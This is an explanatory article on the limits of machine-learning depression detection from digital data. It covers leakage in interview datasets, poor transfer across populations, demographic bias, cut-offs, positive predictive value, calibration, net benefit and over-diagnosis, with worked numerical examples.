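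The original 0.98 is also suspect. Trained annotators often disagree about which tweets show depressive symptoms, so near-perfect agreement between a model and its labels suggests that the labels were easy to predict for some other reason. The Kaggle collection combines posts from several platforms. If most of the "depression" posts came from one platform and most of the "normal" posts from another, the model could have learned to recognise the platforms. To separate the effects of platform and label, researchers would need to collect posts on two platforms from people with the same kind of diagnosis.

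### Phone sensors in other years and populations

Xu and colleagues' four years of student data allow a cleaner test because the university and sensors stayed the same and the depression labels changed little. The researchers ran 18 published algorithms to estimate whether a student had at least mild depressive symptoms, as measured by a questionnaire. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and equals 0.50 at chance.

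| Test | Best result from any algorithm | Result of the algorithm that won the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Later weeks of the same students in the same year | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A whole year left out of training | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| From before the pandemic to after its start, or the reverse | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| The same students in another year | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The algorithm that did best within a single year's data did no better than chance on data from other years. Changes in circumstances explain part of this, since the students' daily step counts fell by nearly half after the March 2020 lockdown. But the results were also poor for students whose data from a different year had been used to train the model, even though information about their own habits should have helped somewhat.

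Some associations did hold in all four years. Students with higher depression scores slept less and unlocked their phones more often at night. These were among the strongest links that Xu and colleagues found, but the correlations were only a little above 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in scores. A behaviour can therefore be consistently linked with depression in a group but provide almost no information about one student's depression. The labels also covered more than depression, because the weekly questionnaire included questions about anxiety.

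The general population is a harder test than another year of students at the same university. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, used location records to separate people with at least mild depressive symptoms from people with none. The AUC was 0.82 among 57 students on one campus and 0.57 among 5,262 app users from across the United States. In the national sample, the location records did no better than age, gender and other demographic facts, which alone reached 0.59. Because the researchers trained a new model in each sample, the study tests the method but does not show how the campus model would have done elsewhere.

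One explanation is that students lead similar lives, which makes a departure from the usual pattern easier to spot. Müller and colleagues tested this by dividing the national sample into more uniform groups, such as women aged 16 to 25, and training a model for each. The AUCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and averaged 0.52. Grouping people by how they moved around did not help either. Similarity alone therefore does not explain the student result, and the remaining explanations are something particular to campus life or chance in a sample of 57. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a 2024 review focused on students, still lists the study with its 0.82, but rates the quality of evidence as very low for every study it covers.

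These results are several years old, but recent work has not overturned them. *PULSE* (2026), which uses language-model agents to interpret phone data, describes transfer between settings as a persistent challenge and recommends reporting results separately for new populations, the same population and personalised models. *OAK-Mind* (2026) proposes language-model agents that infer changes in mental health from sensor data without training on labelled users. Such a system cannot overfit to a group of labelled users, but it could still wrongly assume that anyone who visits fewer places is withdrawing. Feng and colleagues also see language models as a possible solution to poor transfer between users, although their own gains came from adapting models to each individual.

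### Interviews in which the questions reveal the answer

Recorded interviews contain a different shortcut. More than half the results in Fisher and colleagues' review come from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, a family of datasets that includes a set of 189 interviews called DAIC-WOZ. In these interviews, a hidden person controlled an animated interviewer named Ellie, choosing from 191 fixed prompts.

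Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained one model on the participants' answers and another on Ellie's lines alone. On the 35 interviews set aside for evaluation, the F1 score, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups, was 0.85 for the model trained on the participants' answers and 0.88 for the one trained on Ellie's lines. With so few interviews, a gap of 0.03 could be due to one person. The second model did surprisingly well, given that it read nothing the participants said.

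The model relied on a few prompts late in the interview. Ellie could ask anyone whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression, and the model did not rely on that question. But a "yes" led to follow-up questions that revealed the answer, such as "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". When the researchers gave a second type of model only the latter half of Ellie's lines, it scored 0.84, as it did with the whole interview. With only the first half, it scored 0.60. This form of leakage identifies people who already have a psychiatric history.

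In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in two more datasets. One was a version of the interviews with a fully automatic Ellie. The other was ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression and 52 controls. They used a transformer and a simpler keyword-based model. The table shows average F1 scores for two of the datasets.

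| Interviews | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Transformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Keyword-based | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Transformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Keyword-based | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Transformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Keyword-based | 0.59 | 0.62 |

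In the Italian recordings, the interviewers were told to say as little as possible, yet their words were enough to separate patients from controls almost perfectly. The keyword-based model focused on prompts about family, work and the past week, so the interviewers may have spoken differently to patients.

The DAIC-WOZ rows show another source of inflated accuracy. The researchers tried several configurations and reported the score of the one that did best on the development set. When they applied that configuration to the 47 test interviews, the keyword-based model's score for the participants' words fell from 0.85 to 0.59. The test interviews used the same script and interviewer, so the drop occurred without any real change of setting. Many published results on this corpus come from the development set, including the 0.88 and 0.85 in the 2024 study.

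A tool that analysed both sides of telehealth calls could learn to flag the patients whom the clinician was already questioning closely. A keyboard logger such as the one on Ines's phone does not carry this risk because no interviewer is involved.

### Depression or general distress

Even a model that transfers well may be measuring something broader than depression. To investigate this, Kelley and colleagues gave their Twitter users questionnaires on eight other aspects of mental health. They trained a model to predict depression scores from LIWC word counts, then tested it on the 30% of participants held out of training. It explained 2.5% of the variation in depression scores, so using its predictions would reduce the typical error in guessing someone's score by only about 1%.

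The same model, without retraining, explained 4.1% of the variation in generalised anxiety, 3.5% in schizotypy (a tendency to unusual beliefs and perceptions) and 2.5% in social anxiety. It did worse on eating disorders, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and apathy, and failed on alcohol abuse and impulsivity. The test group had only about 300 people, so the order of the top few could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the model predicted depression better than anxiety.

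Word counts also added little to age and gender. A model with age, gender and the real word counts explained 4.5% of the variation in depression, compared with 3.9% when the word counts were scrambled. Kelley and colleagues found that performance rose with the amount of text, but it reached only 4.3% even for the quarter of users with the most tweets.

Word counts are an old method, and embeddings would probably do better. They did in Emden and colleagues' voice diaries, although those participants were asked how they had felt. A more powerful method might also improve predictions of anxiety just as much, leaving the model no more specific to depression. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* (2026) still leaves open whether the language features it links to depressive symptoms are specific to depression or reflect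 negative emotion in general.

Part of the overlap is real, because depression and anxiety often occur together. Alkhamees (2026), in *When Users Log Mood After Assessment*, analysed data from Talbinah, an Arabic-language mental health platform in Saudi Arabia where users can log one of nine moods at any time and complete questionnaires. The share of a user's entries that were sad, frustrated or tired correlated at 0.27 with the PHQ-9 score and 0.21 with the score on an anxiety questionnaire. The two questionnaire scores correlated at 0.58. If the mood entries reflected only what the PHQ-9 measures, this overlap between the questionnaires would give them an expected correlation with anxiety of about 0.15 (0.58 × 0.27). The observed 0.21 suggests that the entries also capture other distress, though measurement error in the questionnaires could account for some of the excess.

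The difference between 0.27 and 0.21 was statistically significant, so the entries did contain some information specific to depression, but they were a poor screening test. Among 4,236 adults, the share of negative entries separated those who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 from the rest with an AUC of 0.62, and none of four machine-learning models did significantly better. Also, 81% of the entries dated from the day of the questionnaire or later, when users may already have known their score or started treatment. A screening tool would have only the earlier entries. The AUC was 0.59 for the 1,231 users who had earlier entries, and it fell to 0.50 when Alkhamees counted everyone else as having no negative moods.

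Alkhamees founded Talbinah and has a financial interest in it, which makes an unfavourable result more credible. However, the sample was unusual because 81% of the users scored 10 or more. People who choose to take a depression questionnaire often already suspect that something is wrong.

How specific a tool needs to be depends on what happens to the people it flags. If a clinician examines all of them, a patient with an anxiety disorder may still benefit from the visit. If an app gives them a depression module instead, that patient gets the wrong help, and someone who is grieving or exhausted may get help they do not need. A developer who advertises a depression detector should at least report how well its score predicts anxiety.

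### Accuracy in different groups of people

A tool's average performance can hide a group for whom it works poorly. Suppose a model detects 80% of depressed people in a group that makes up four-fifths of users, but only 40% in the remaining fifth. If depression is equally common in both groups, the model's overall sensitivity is 72%, even though it misses most depressed people in the smaller group.

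Frequent use of "I" is one of the best-known language markers of depression, but its link with depression appears to vary by race. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) found in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* that the use of "I" in Facebook posts rose with depression among white users but not among Black users. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, their model was more than three times less predictive for Black users. It still performed poorly when they trained it on posts by Black users, so a lack of such posts in the original training data cannot fully explain the gap.

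Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in the language of Black people. De Freitas (2024) replied in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that the public setting may explain the result. Many people hide their feelings on social media for fear of being judged, and Black users who also face racism have more reason to do so, so the signs might appear in private conversations. Rai, speaking to Penn Today, also mentioned stigma and the possibility that the model needed more data from Black users. More posts would help if the sample was too small, and private text would help if users were holding back, but neither would help if the markers do not exist. Researchers could compare these explanations by repeating the analysis on keyboard records, which include private messages, from the same people.

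Phone sensors raise a similar problem. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, found that different behaviours predicted depression in different demographic and socioeconomic groups. Their tool ranked some groups of people with depression at lower risk than groups of healthier people.

This kind of error can occur even if the model separates depressed from healthy people perfectly within every group. For example, a model might give healthy office workers a score of 0.1, depressed office workers 0.4, healthy night-shift nurses 0.6 and depressed nurses 0.9. The AUC is 1 within each occupation, but every healthy nurse ranks above every depressed office worker. If the four groups are the same size, the overall AUC is 0.75, and a cut-off of 0.5 flags all the nurses and none of the office workers.

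Müller and colleagues found no strong, systematic bias against minority groups in their national sample. Only people in rural areas appeared repeatedly among the groups with the lowest AUCs. But they measured accuracy separately within each group, which cannot detect the error in the nurses example. Their model was also close to chance overall, so its accuracy had little room to differ between groups.

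Adler and colleagues recommend considering tools tailored to particular populations. Müller and colleagues built separate models for each group, and the average AUC was 0.52, which shows that tailoring does not help when the signal is weak. Tailoring may work better with a wider range of sensors than location alone, but a developer would have to test that for each group.

### Who the published studies included

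Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, reviewed 47 studies, most of them on depression, and found that none had a sample representative of social media users. About two-thirds used Twitter (the review gives both 63.8% and 32 of 47, which is 68%), and only 8 studies combined data from several platforms. More than 90% analysed posts in English. About 80% chose their samples by convenience or by searching for keywords, so people who never mention their mental health were less likely to be included.

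The review also found problems with how researchers built and tested their models. Eight studies (17%) did not divide their data properly or did not report how they divided it. Only 13 tuned the settings of every model they compared, so comparisons in the others may have favoured whichever model was tuned more. In Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media*, Cao attributed such mistakes partly to researchers from outside computer science who do not know its basic standards.

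One of the studies that Cao and colleagues criticise for uneven tuning matches Kelley and colleagues' sample in average age and share of women. Cao and colleagues say the study tuned its main model but left a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on its default settings. Kelley and colleagues used random forests to compare keyword labels with questionnaire labels. Better tuning might have raised both AUCs, but it probably would not have closed the gap between 0.83 and 0.57.

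The literature search ended in July 2024, so the review largely predates the use of large language models that need no training. These models make some of its criticisms less relevant, such as those about tuning and about how software handles phrases like "not happy". The narrow choice of platforms and languages remains a problem, since a prompted model also needs a test on the people it is meant for. Cao and colleagues judged each study by ten questions about its sample, text processing, settings, data split and measures of accuracy. None covers testing the finished model on another platform or population, so a study could satisfy every question about evaluation with a random split of one collection of tweets.

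## Thresholds, prevalence and the number of false positives

Even a model that held up on new people and platforms would only give each person a score, and someone would still have to decide which scores lead to an examination. The number of false positives depends on that decision and on how common depression is among the people tested.

### From a score to a flag

Ines's app gave her a score of 0.71 and flagged her because its cut-off is 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.8, it would not have flagged her. Many classification programs use 0.5 by default, so perhaps nobody chose this cut-off.

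Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues argue in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019) that a cut-off should follow from what happens to people on either side of it. If a model's probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off is:

cut-off = harm of a false positive / (harm of a false positive + benefit of a true positive)

A clinic that would accept four unnecessary examinations to find one depressed patient should examine everyone whose probability of depression is at least 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. A cut-off of 50% implies that an unnecessary examination does as much harm as finding a depressed patient does good.

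Developers often choose the cut-off with a statistical rule. A common one maximises sensitivity + specificity − 1, which treats the two as equally important. *Machine Learning for Depression Screening and Intervention* (2026) instead prioritises sensitivity to minimise missed cases, and Cao and colleagues also favour finding as many depressed users as possible, even if false positives rise. This is sensible where false positives have minor consequences, but the developer does not pay for the follow-up examinations. Wynants and colleagues point out that where waiting lists are long, a false positive also delays treatment for someone who needs it. The same model may therefore need a higher cut-off in one health service than in another, so each service should set its own, and developers should report results at several cut-offs.

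The cut-off problem is less visible in tools that prompt a language model. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 small open models rate 189 of the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus interviews under many instructions, and counted a rating of 10 or more on the PHQ-8 scale as a flag. Two of the models ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but they produced very different lists of flagged people per 100 people, 30 of whom had screened positive on the questionnaire.

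| Model | Flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 29 | 51 | 1 |

Trivial changes to the instructions also affected the totals. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share flagged shifted by a median of 21 percentage points. The share varied less with larger models, but still by tens of points. Lin did not test the strongest commercial models.

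A clinic could avoid choosing a score threshold by flagging only as many people as it can examine, starting with the highest scores. This sets the workload, but who gets flagged still depends on the rater. When Lin had reasonably accurate raters each select the same number of people, pairs of raters disagreed about 18% of participants on average.

### Positive predictive value

Suppose a tool has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a service uses it on 1,000 people. If 100 of them are depressed, the tool flags 80 of those 100. It also flags 20% of the other 900, which is 180 people. Only 80 of the 260 flags are right, or 31%. In general:

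positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

| Prevalence | Depressed | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 20 |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 196 | 7.5% | 4 |

Odds give the same result more quickly. This tool is four times as likely to flag a depressed person as someone who is not depressed (80% against 20%), so a flag multiplies the odds of depression by four. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, and odds of 1 to 49 become 4 to 49. The flag is equally strong evidence in each case, but where depression is rare, the odds are much lower to begin with.

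Raising specificity increases the share of correct flags far more than raising sensitivity does. At 2% prevalence, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% would add only four true positives per 1,000 people screened. If sensitivity stayed at 80%, the tool would need a specificity of about 98.4% for half of its flags to be correct.

The formula uses the prevalence of depression among the people screened, which excludes anyone already diagnosed. *Universal Depression Screening in Primary Care* (Shaughnessy, 2022) summarises an analysis that assumed 5% of primary care patients had undiagnosed depression at any visit. At that prevalence, the tool would correctly flag 40 of every 1,000 people screened and wrongly flag 190.

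### Accuracy and F1 from balanced data

Research datasets often contain a much higher proportion of depressed people than a screening service would see, because random recruitment finds few cases, as happened in *Using Digital Phenotyping for Depression Screening in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*. In *Depression Detection on Social Media with Large Language Models*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note that social media datasets usually have one depressed user for every one or four others, and they tested their own system at one in 20. Owen and colleagues tested on 75 positive and 75 negative tweets, although they had made one of their two training sets more realistic by including only 10.5% positive tweets. In the 2017 test set of eRisk, a widely used benchmark, 12.9% of users were labelled depressed, according to *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression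 Detection* (2019).

The table shows what happens to the usual headline figures when the tool with 80% sensitivity and specificity meets other populations.

| Prevalence | Accuracy of the tool | Accuracy of flagging nobody | F1 of the tool | F1 of flagging everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 80% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Accuracy stays at 80% only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would also score 80% on balanced data, but 72% at a prevalence of 10%. F1 falls steeply because it depends on the share of flags that are correct. F1 also depends on which group the researcher calls positive. At 10% prevalence, the tool's F1 is 0.44 for finding depressed people and 0.88 for finding people who are not depressed, although the flags are identical.

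*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria. A measure had to reward a model for giving the correct probabilities, and had to be either purely statistical or properly weigh the harms of wrong decisions. The F1 score was the only measure that failed both criteria.

A researcher with a balanced test set can still estimate the predictive value by reweighting. With 500 depressed people and 500 controls, each control has to count nine times to represent a population where 10% are depressed. The tool's 100 false flags then count as 900 against 400 true ones, which gives the correct predictive value of 31%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* argues for this weighting when researchers have sampled cases and controls separately.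 It works only if the depressed people and controls in the study resemble the depressed and non-depressed people in the population.

### The spectrum effect

A study that leaves out people with intermediate symptoms will overstate both sensitivity and specificity, however the researcher weights the results. One test of Rykov and colleagues' wearable model left these people out.

Suppose half of depressed people have severe depression and half have a mild episode, and the tool flags 95% of the severe cases but only 65% of the mild ones. Among people without depression, suppose 70% have few symptoms and 30% are unhappy, exhausted or anxious, and the tool clears 95% of the first group but only 45% of the second. Its overall sensitivity and specificity are then both 80%. A study that compared only severely ill patients with healthy volunteers would find 95% for both. At 10% prevalence, those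 results would imply that 68% of flagged people are depressed, when the true figure would be 31%.

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The test has 97% sensitivity and specificity when the cases come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the controls from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity in the general population. At a prevalence of 10%, a doctor who relied on the clinic figures would believe that 78% of positive results were right, when only 50% were. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 accuracy studies, which found that studies that sampled patients and controls separately overestimated performance threefold compared with those that recruited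 a single group.

The effect does not always inflate both sensitivity and specificity. If a developer tests a tool on patients whose doctors already suspect depression, those without it will still have many symptoms, so specificity may rise and sensitivity fall when the tool moves to the general population.

Accuracy estimates for wearables are inflated in the usual way. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 studies and found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93%. With those figures, 59% of flags would be correct at 10% prevalence. But most of the studies compared patients with healthy people, and 10 of them analysed the same 55 people, 23 of whom were depressed. (The review gives the number as 11, but its table lists one of those as a separate study of adolescents.) For recognising depressive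 episodes, the pooled specificity was only 65%, based on three datasets. With that specificity, even at a sensitivity of 86%, about 21% of flags would be correct at 10% prevalence.

The Garmin study combined outpatients in treatment for depression with students from a project that had excluded anyone scoring 14 or more on the PHQ-9 at the start. The outpatients averaged 15 and the students about 7. Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues (2026), in *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples*, acknowledge that people with mild symptoms were under-represented and that the contrast between active illness and health probably drove the predictions.

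### Repeated testing

Unlike a questionnaire given once, an app can score a person every week. Suppose a tool has a weekly specificity of 95%. If its errors in different weeks are unrelated, a person without depression has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of going 12 weeks without a flag, so 46% of people without depression would receive at least one false flag. Over a year, 93% would.

Suppose a tool with a weekly sensitivity of 80% screens 1,000 people for 12 weeks, and 100 of them are depressed throughout. In any week, it flags 80 depressed people and 45 others, so 64% of its flags are correct. After 12 weeks, it has flagged practically all of the depressed people and about 414 others, so only 19% of the people flagged at least once are depressed.

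Errors in successive weeks are usually related, partly because a two-week window that moves forward one week at a time shares half its data with the previous window. Stable traits can also cause repeated errors. In Lin's study, talkative participants received more flags than their questionnaire scores predicted, as did participants below the cut-off who had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Such people would tend to receive false flags repeatedly. The Garmin model also relied on differences between people rather than changes within one person.

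If the errors were perfectly correlated, the same 5% of healthy people would be flagged every week and the other 95% would never be flagged. In an intermediate case, 10% of healthy people might be like Ines, with rotating shifts or other habits that trigger the tool in 32% of weeks, while the rest trigger it in 2%. The average weekly false-positive rate would still be 5%, but 29% of healthy people would receive at least one false flag in 12 weeks, compared with 46% if the errors were independent.

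Correlation does not change the total number of false flags. In all three cases the 900 healthy people receive about 540 in 12 weeks. Correlation concentrates them on fewer people, who then look like persistent cases. It also makes it less effective to act only when the tool flags someone two weeks running. With unrelated errors, this rule would cut the false-positive rate from 5% in a single week to 0.25% in any pair of consecutive weeks. In the mixed example it would cut it to about 1.1%, and nearly all the people still flagged would be in the group with unusual habits.

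Monitoring also changes the relevant prevalence. Once an app has flagged the people who were ill when they installed it, only new episodes remain to be detected. If about 6% of people have an episode in a year, as Mikkelsen and colleagues report, at most about one in 1,000 will begin one in any given week. Per 1,000 people monitored, a tool with 95% specificity would produce about 50 false flags that week and roughly one true one.

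### Calibration in a new population

A cut-off such as 20% makes sense only if a score of 20% means a 20% chance of depression. In *Calibration* (2019), Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two models for predicting cardiovascular disease that had almost the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776) in 2 million British patients. At a cut-off of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

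A model trained on balanced data, with equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people, overestimates the probability of depression in populations where it is less common. Suppose the model gives a person a 90% chance of depression, or odds of 9 to 1. In a population with 10% prevalence, the odds of depression before screening are one ninth of those in the training data, so the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. At 2% prevalence, it gives about 16%.

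Some developers balance their data by duplicating depressed users, discarding users without depression or generating artificial cases until the groups are equal. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tried all three methods on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. None improved the AUC, and all made the predicted probabilities less accurate. None of the datasets concerned depression, but the mechanism is the same. Developers usually balance data to find more cases, and *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) notes that lowering the cut-off does this without changing the probabilities.

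Recalibration corrects a finished model for a new setting. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) sets out the simplest version, which adds the same number to every person's sum *s* before the model converts it into a probability. The analyst chooses the number so that the average probability in a small labelled sample equals the share of that sample who have the condition. Suppose 15% of the people in the model's training data were depressed, but only 5% of the app's users are. If nothing else differs, the correction is about −1.2. Ines's sum falls from 0.90 to −0.31 and her probability from 0.71 to 0.42, below the app's cut-off. Everyone's rank stays the same, so the AUC does not change.

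Populations often differ in more than prevalence. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built on patients of whom 31% had the disease, and later tested in Austria on patients of whom 44% did. The model's predictions there were too high and too extreme, although the difference in prevalence alone would have made them too low. Adding a single number cannot correct predictions that are too extreme, so the researchers had to re-estimate the model's weights.

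Local labels are therefore necessary, but collecting enough of them can take a lot of work. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 people with the condition and 200 without to check calibration precisely. At 5% prevalence, finding 200 depressed people would take about 4,000 interviews. Lin raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% by resetting the cut-offs with only 40 labelled participants. But the labels were questionnaire scores, and about 30% of participants were positive. At 5% prevalence, 40 people would include about two cases. One type of correction also failed on a second, closely related set of interviews, where 34% of participants were positive but the correction reduced the median share flagged from 51% to 23%.

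Few studies of depression models report calibration. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) does, and gives an average gap of 4 percentage points between predicted and observed frequencies. An error of that size hardly matters for a patient with a 60% prediction, but it could nearly double a prediction of 5%, and most people in a screening population would have predictions near that. Accuracy and F1 will not reveal the problem, and both got worse when Van Calster, Collins and colleagues corrected the probabilities of an ovarian cancer model.

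### Net benefit

A tool with many false positives may still be worth using, and one with few may not be. Decision-curve analysis compares a tool with the two things a service could do without it, which are to flag nobody or to flag everybody. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the method. The analyst first asks for the threshold probability *p*, the lowest chance of depression at which an examination is worthwhile, and then calculates:

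net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

The last term is the weight given to a false positive relative to a true positive. At a threshold of 20% it is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, because a service that examines anyone with at least a one-in-five chance of depression accepts up to four false positives for each true positive.

At 10% prevalence, the tool with 80% sensitivity and specificity has a net benefit of 80/1,000 − 180/1,000 × 0.25 = 0.035, equivalent to finding 35 depressed people per 1,000 screened with no false positives. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everybody has a net benefit of 100/1,000 − 900/1,000 × 0.25 = −0.125. The tool is therefore the best of the three options at this threshold, even though 69% of the people it flags are not depressed.

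The result depends on the threshold. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people.

| Threshold probability | Tool | Flag everybody | Flag nobody | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76 | 82 | 0 | Flag everybody |
| 10% | 60 | 0 | 0 | Tool |
| 20% | 35 | −125 | 0 | Tool |
| 40% | −40 | −500 | 0 | Flag nobody |

The tool is the best choice if a service's threshold for examining someone is between a 2.7% and a 31% chance of depression. Those are the rates of depression among the people the tool clears (20 of 740) and the people it flags (80 of 260). A service that would examine someone with a 2% chance has no reason to skip the people the tool clears, and for a service that requires a 40% chance, a flag is not enough to justify an examination.

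At 2% prevalence, the threshold range falls to between 0.5% and 7.5%. At that prevalence and a threshold of 20%, the net benefit is 16/1,000 − 196/1,000 × 0.25 = −0.033, so the service would do better without the tool.

Net benefit assumes that finding a depressed person does some good. The less an examination and treatment help, the higher the threshold should be. The formula also ignores the burden of the test, which Vickers and colleagues describe a way to subtract. The analyst estimates how many people it would be worth testing to find one case if the test were perfect. If that number is 200, the burden is 1/200, or 0.005, which reduces a net benefit of 0.035 to 0.030. An app that reads private messages burdens users more than one that counts steps, so fewer people would be worth testing per case and the deduction would be larger.

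### A cheap first filter

Developers can reply that a flag is only the first step. Mammograms and blood tests also produce many false positives, and a second test rules them out. Suppose a service used the depression tool on 1,000 people at 10% prevalence and gave the PHQ-9 only to the 260 it flagged. At 85% sensitivity and specificity, the questionnaire would be positive for 68 of the 80 depressed people and 27 of the 180 others. Clinicians would then interview 95 people and find 68 with depression. If the service gave everyone the PHQ-9, clinicians would interview 220 people and find 85. Using the tool first would save 125 interviews but miss 17 more people with depression.

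The argument holds only if the second step makes different mistakes from the first. Something like Ines's night shifts could raise both scores. If the questionnaire wrongly confirmed 40% of the false flags for this reason, 72 healthy people would reach the interview instead of 27, and fewer than half of those interviewed would be depressed.

A two-step screening design can easily look better than it is. *Sequential screening for depression in humanitarian emergencies*, which surveyed Syrian refugees, simulated the PHQ-2 (the first two questions of the PHQ-9) followed by the PHQ-8 and reports no false positives, against a usual 60% to 70% at 10% prevalence. But the study did not use a diagnostic interview. If the PHQ-8 is both the second step and the standard, nobody who screens positive on it can count as a false positive.

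The second step also has to be available, and a six-month waiting list does not meet that requirement. At 2% prevalence, clinicians would have to examine 212 people to find 16 with depression, or about 13 for each case. Agarwal and Lang warn that time spent on false positives is taken from patients with established mental illness or urgent problems.

A filter places little burden on the people it flags only if the flag leads to a few questions, and nobody writes a prescription, adds to the person's record or sends a notification that could frighten a teenager before that second step.

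Finally, people whom the filter clears do not go on to the second step. At 10% prevalence, they include 20 of the 100 depressed people. These 20 are no worse off if their doctors ignore the cleared result and stay as alert as before. But if a doctor is reassured by it and does not ask a tired, withdrawn patient about her mood, the filter has made her care worse.

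## From a false positive to over-diagnosis and unneeded treatment

A false positive does little harm if a clinician recognises it at the first visit. Otherwise, the flagged person can end up with an unnecessary diagnosis and prescription. A correct flag can also do harm, because diagnosing a mild episode that would soon have passed may hurt the person more than it helps.

### False flag, misdiagnosis, over-diagnosis and overtreatment

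Ines's app flagged her because of her night shifts, and she does not have major depressive disorder. Marek, a hypothetical colleague also flagged by the app, meets the criteria. Since a break-up three weeks ago he has felt low and worthless, slept badly, eaten little and made mistakes at work because he cannot concentrate.

| Event | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive flag | The tool flags someone who does not have the disorder. | The app flags Ines. |
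| Misdiagnosis | A clinician diagnoses depression in someone who does not meet the criteria. | A doctor hears that Ines is tired and sleeps badly, and records depression. |
| Over-diagnosis | The diagnosis meets the criteria but brings no net benefit. | Marek would have recovered within weeks anyway, and the diagnosis makes his insurance dearer. |
| Overtreatment | A treatment does the person no net good. | Either of them takes an antidepressant, gets side effects and gains nothing. |

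Overtreatment can happen even when the diagnosis is correct and useful. *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* (Brodersen, 2017) distinguishes treating an over-diagnosed condition from giving a treatment that the best available evidence shows to be useless. A doctor who gives a severely depressed patient an ineffective remedy is overtreating, although the diagnosis is right.

Brodersen defines over-diagnosis as the diagnosis of abnormalities that would never cause symptoms, illness or death. That definition fits a slow-growing tumour in a person who feels well, but not depression, because nobody meets the criteria without symptoms. *Overdiagnosis of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children and Adolescents*, a review of another condition that doctors identify from behaviour, instead defines over-diagnosis as a diagnosis whose net effect on the person is unfavourable. Marek's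 diagnosis could be over-diagnosis in this sense even though his suffering is real.

### Why the boundaries blur in depression

No blood test or scan can show whether Marek has the disorder, so a doctor has to judge whether his distress goes beyond an ordinary reaction to a break-up. A colleague who thought his reaction was ordinary would call the diagnosis a misdiagnosis, while one who agreed that he met the criteria could at most call it over-diagnosis. Doctors often disagree on such judgments, as the kappa of 0.28 in the DSM-5 field trials suggests.

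Whether a correct diagnosis helps also depends on how long the episode lasts and whether another follows. Sikorski (2025) reports in *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback* that many episodes end within a year, but that estimates of the share of people whose episodes last longer range from 12% to 61%. Marek's doctor cannot tell at the first visit how long his will last. The risk of another episode after a first one is 40% to 60%, so a diagnosis that does nothing for him this month might help him recognise the next episode early.

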